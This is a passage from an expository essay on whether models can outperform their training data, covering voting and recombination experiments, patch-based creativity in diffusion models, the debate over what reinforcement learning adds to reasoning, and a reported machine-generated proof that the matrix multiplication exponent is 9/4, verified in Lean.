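Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence of a model finding solutions that experts couldn't. The model's good moves were ones that many weak players already preferred. Still, most positions after about the sixteenth move occurred only once in the data, so the model was playing well in positions it had never encountered.

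### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar order

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outdo its sources, one of which is voting. The researchers trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated writers about a fictional world. When each of 100 writers was right about 20% of the facts and their errors were random, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single writer.

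The second way works even at temperature 1, because it depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field and right half the time in the other's. On a test covering both fields equally, each scores 75%. If each of them wrote 90% of the text in their own field, a model that matches the text exactly scores 95%. The model is fully in-distribution and scores higher than either of its sources, although each correct answer it gives was already known to one of them.

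The third way does produce something new. Suppose one writer knows that Ada's teacher was Boris, and another knows that Boris was born in Lund. Neither can say where Ada's teacher was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on facts like these, plus 80,000 two-step questions where one writer knew both facts. The model correctly answered 34% of questions that combined two writers' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guess from word statistics. When it could write down the intermediate step ("Ada's teacher was Boris"), its accuracy rose above 60%. Writing down that step split the problem into two familiar questions that only had to be combined in a new way.

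These results are better than those of Zhao, Tan and colleagues, whose small model almost never got a new pair of familiar letter operations right. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Accuracy on the new combinations rose steadily as Abreu and colleagues added examples of combining facts, while Zhao's model was trained on instructions with hardly any variety. But even at 60% accuracy, four in ten new combinations came out wrong, and the wrong ones would have looked just like the right ones.

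Whether familiar steps make a sensible whole depends on how they fit together. If every step in a proof follows from earlier ones, the conclusion is true even if the proof is strange. But every small part of a picture can be right while the whole is impossible.

### Trousers with three legs

Diffusion models can create new images only because they don't fit their training set perfectly. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how this works in one common type of network. A convolutional network computes each pixel from a small patch around it and applies the same calculation everywhere in the image. Because it can't match the whole picture to a training image this way, it pulls each patch towards a similar patch from some training image, possibly from a different place in that image. The result is a mosaic of patches that agree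 with their neighbours.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. A model that fit the training data perfectly would produce only those two images. The patch-based calculation can produce any image in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. An image that is black on the left and white on the right meets this condition, although no training image has two colours. A single black pixel on a white background doesn't meet it, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white.

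Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into formulas that need no training, then ran the formulas and trained networks from the same starting noise. On four collections of small images, the formulas closely predicted the individual pictures generated by the best-matching network, with a median R² of 0.94 to 0.96.

The formulas also reproduced the networks' mistakes, including trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. In the last stages of generation, each pixel depends only on an area less than about five pixels wide, so the network fills in a leg on one side of the picture without any information about how many legs are on the other. Each patch is a normal piece of clothing, and only the number of legs or sleeves is wrong.

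Aithal and colleagues attributed extra fingers in generated pictures to blending in a network's internal representation. Kamb and Ganguli's explanation has stronger evidence because it predicts particular pictures. But it applies less well to networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network, its predictions had a median R² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only reproduces training images. That network's pictures often resembled the predicted mosaic with a more coherent object carved out of it.

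In these pictures, the nonsense comes from missing connections between distant parts, not from going beyond the training images.

### Whether RL adds ability or only reliability

The models in these experiments learned only to predict their data. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning (RL), and researchers disagree about whether RL lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

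Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems. On each attempt, the base model solves the first 5% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

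| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 81% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and picture-based problems, using open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised a model's pass@1 on its training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered its pass@256.

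With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved in a collection of school mathematics. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. Luck is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

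The base model assigned high probability (low perplexity) to the RL-trained model's solutions, as it did to the solutions it was most likely to write itself. This was tested on only two problems, but it suggests that RL had concentrated the model on one part of its original distribution. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did better than its base model however many attempts each was allowed.

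Other researchers have taken both sides. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) agrees that the base model limits what RL can achieve. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged RL can get past this limit, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can do so with a curriculum, which means choosing the order of the training problems.

The limit can't be absolute, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues note. They are asking what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts, and the answer may be different for long pieces of work. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would need about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts to complete the proof. If RL on shorter problems raised the success rate per step to 99%, the model would complete the proof 37% of the time.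 RL would have made the proof practically achievable using only steps the base model could already produce.

The base model's advantage at high k is also useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer. In the example, about three of its 256 answers to the second problem are correct, and the user would have to pick them out from the rest.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The usual way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described it as the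 goal.

The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two parts of the result, both from OpenAI's collection of machine-generated mathematics. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable when the entries are complex numbers. Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs and extended the result to other number systems. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives a concrete method. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. For matrices with a million rows, n² is a trillion and n^2.25 is about 32 trillion.

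The second proof assumes that some method of multiplying matrices beats 9/4 and derives a contradiction. It concerns networks of simple calculations that check whether all the words in a list are different. Such a method would make it possible to compress these networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than a minimum size that the proof establishes separately.

Voting can't explain this discovery, because a vote among experts would probably have chosen 2. A model that only repeated the most common opinion in its training data would have given the same wrong answer. Recombination explains the discovery better, at least in part. The proofs use Strassen's theory of tensors (tables with more than two dimensions) and sorting networks, both of which people had written about for decades. But the second proof also contains long new constructions, which recombination may not fully explain.

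### What the check in Lean contributed

OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, which checks every step against fixed rules. Readers can therefore rely on the proof without following all 111 pages, but they still have to read the statement to make sure it is the intended theorem. According to Maier, the statement is short and readable. It defines a program as a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, and counts each as one operation. The claim is that the best possible exponent is 9/4 over every field (a number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

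The Lean version leaves out division, which the paper allows, and the paper's minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each size of matrix. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite fields don't need it.

Maier noted that the written argument depends on other new manuscripts. An audit published on 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), found that the Lean version includes its own proof of the limit on the networks instead of taking the limit from those manuscripts. The auditors rebuilt the roughly 258,000-line proof and ran it through two separate checking programs. Both accepted it, with no missing steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

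Without such a check, errors can get through. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers from the same collection after someone found a sign error. None had a Lean version, and OpenAI had warned that some results without one "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). A paper with a wrong sign looks just as much like mathematics as a correct one, so measuring how closely it resembles human text probably wouldn't have revealed the error.

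### Whether closeness to human text still matters

Training on human mathematics matters as well as the check, because Lean can reject bad proofs but can't supply good ones. A program that picked 1,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about a one in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ chance of writing any particular proof of that length. Training makes the candidates good enough to be worth checking. It also provides the questions, since Lean accepts true statements whether or not they are important, and people had been asking about this exponent for more than fifty years.

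An output can make sense without being checked. The chess models chose their moves without outside verification, and Stockfish only measured how well they played. Many of the new pictures that Kamb and Ganguli studied also made sense unchecked. Checking helps people find the good outputs among the unusual ones, which matters more as good outputs become rarer.

Suppose a careful reader accepts 1% of faulty texts and never rejects a sound one. If 99% of a model's ordinary answers are sound, only about one in 10,000 of the answers the reader accepts will be faulty. But if the model is attempting a famous open problem and only one proof in 10,000 is sound, about 99% of the proofs the reader accepts will be faulty. With a checker that accepted only one faulty proof in a billion, almost none of the accepted proofs would be faulty. Fields such as economic policy and military strategy have no such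 checker, so people who ask a model for something better than anyone has thought of are in the same position as the reader judging proofs of the open problem.
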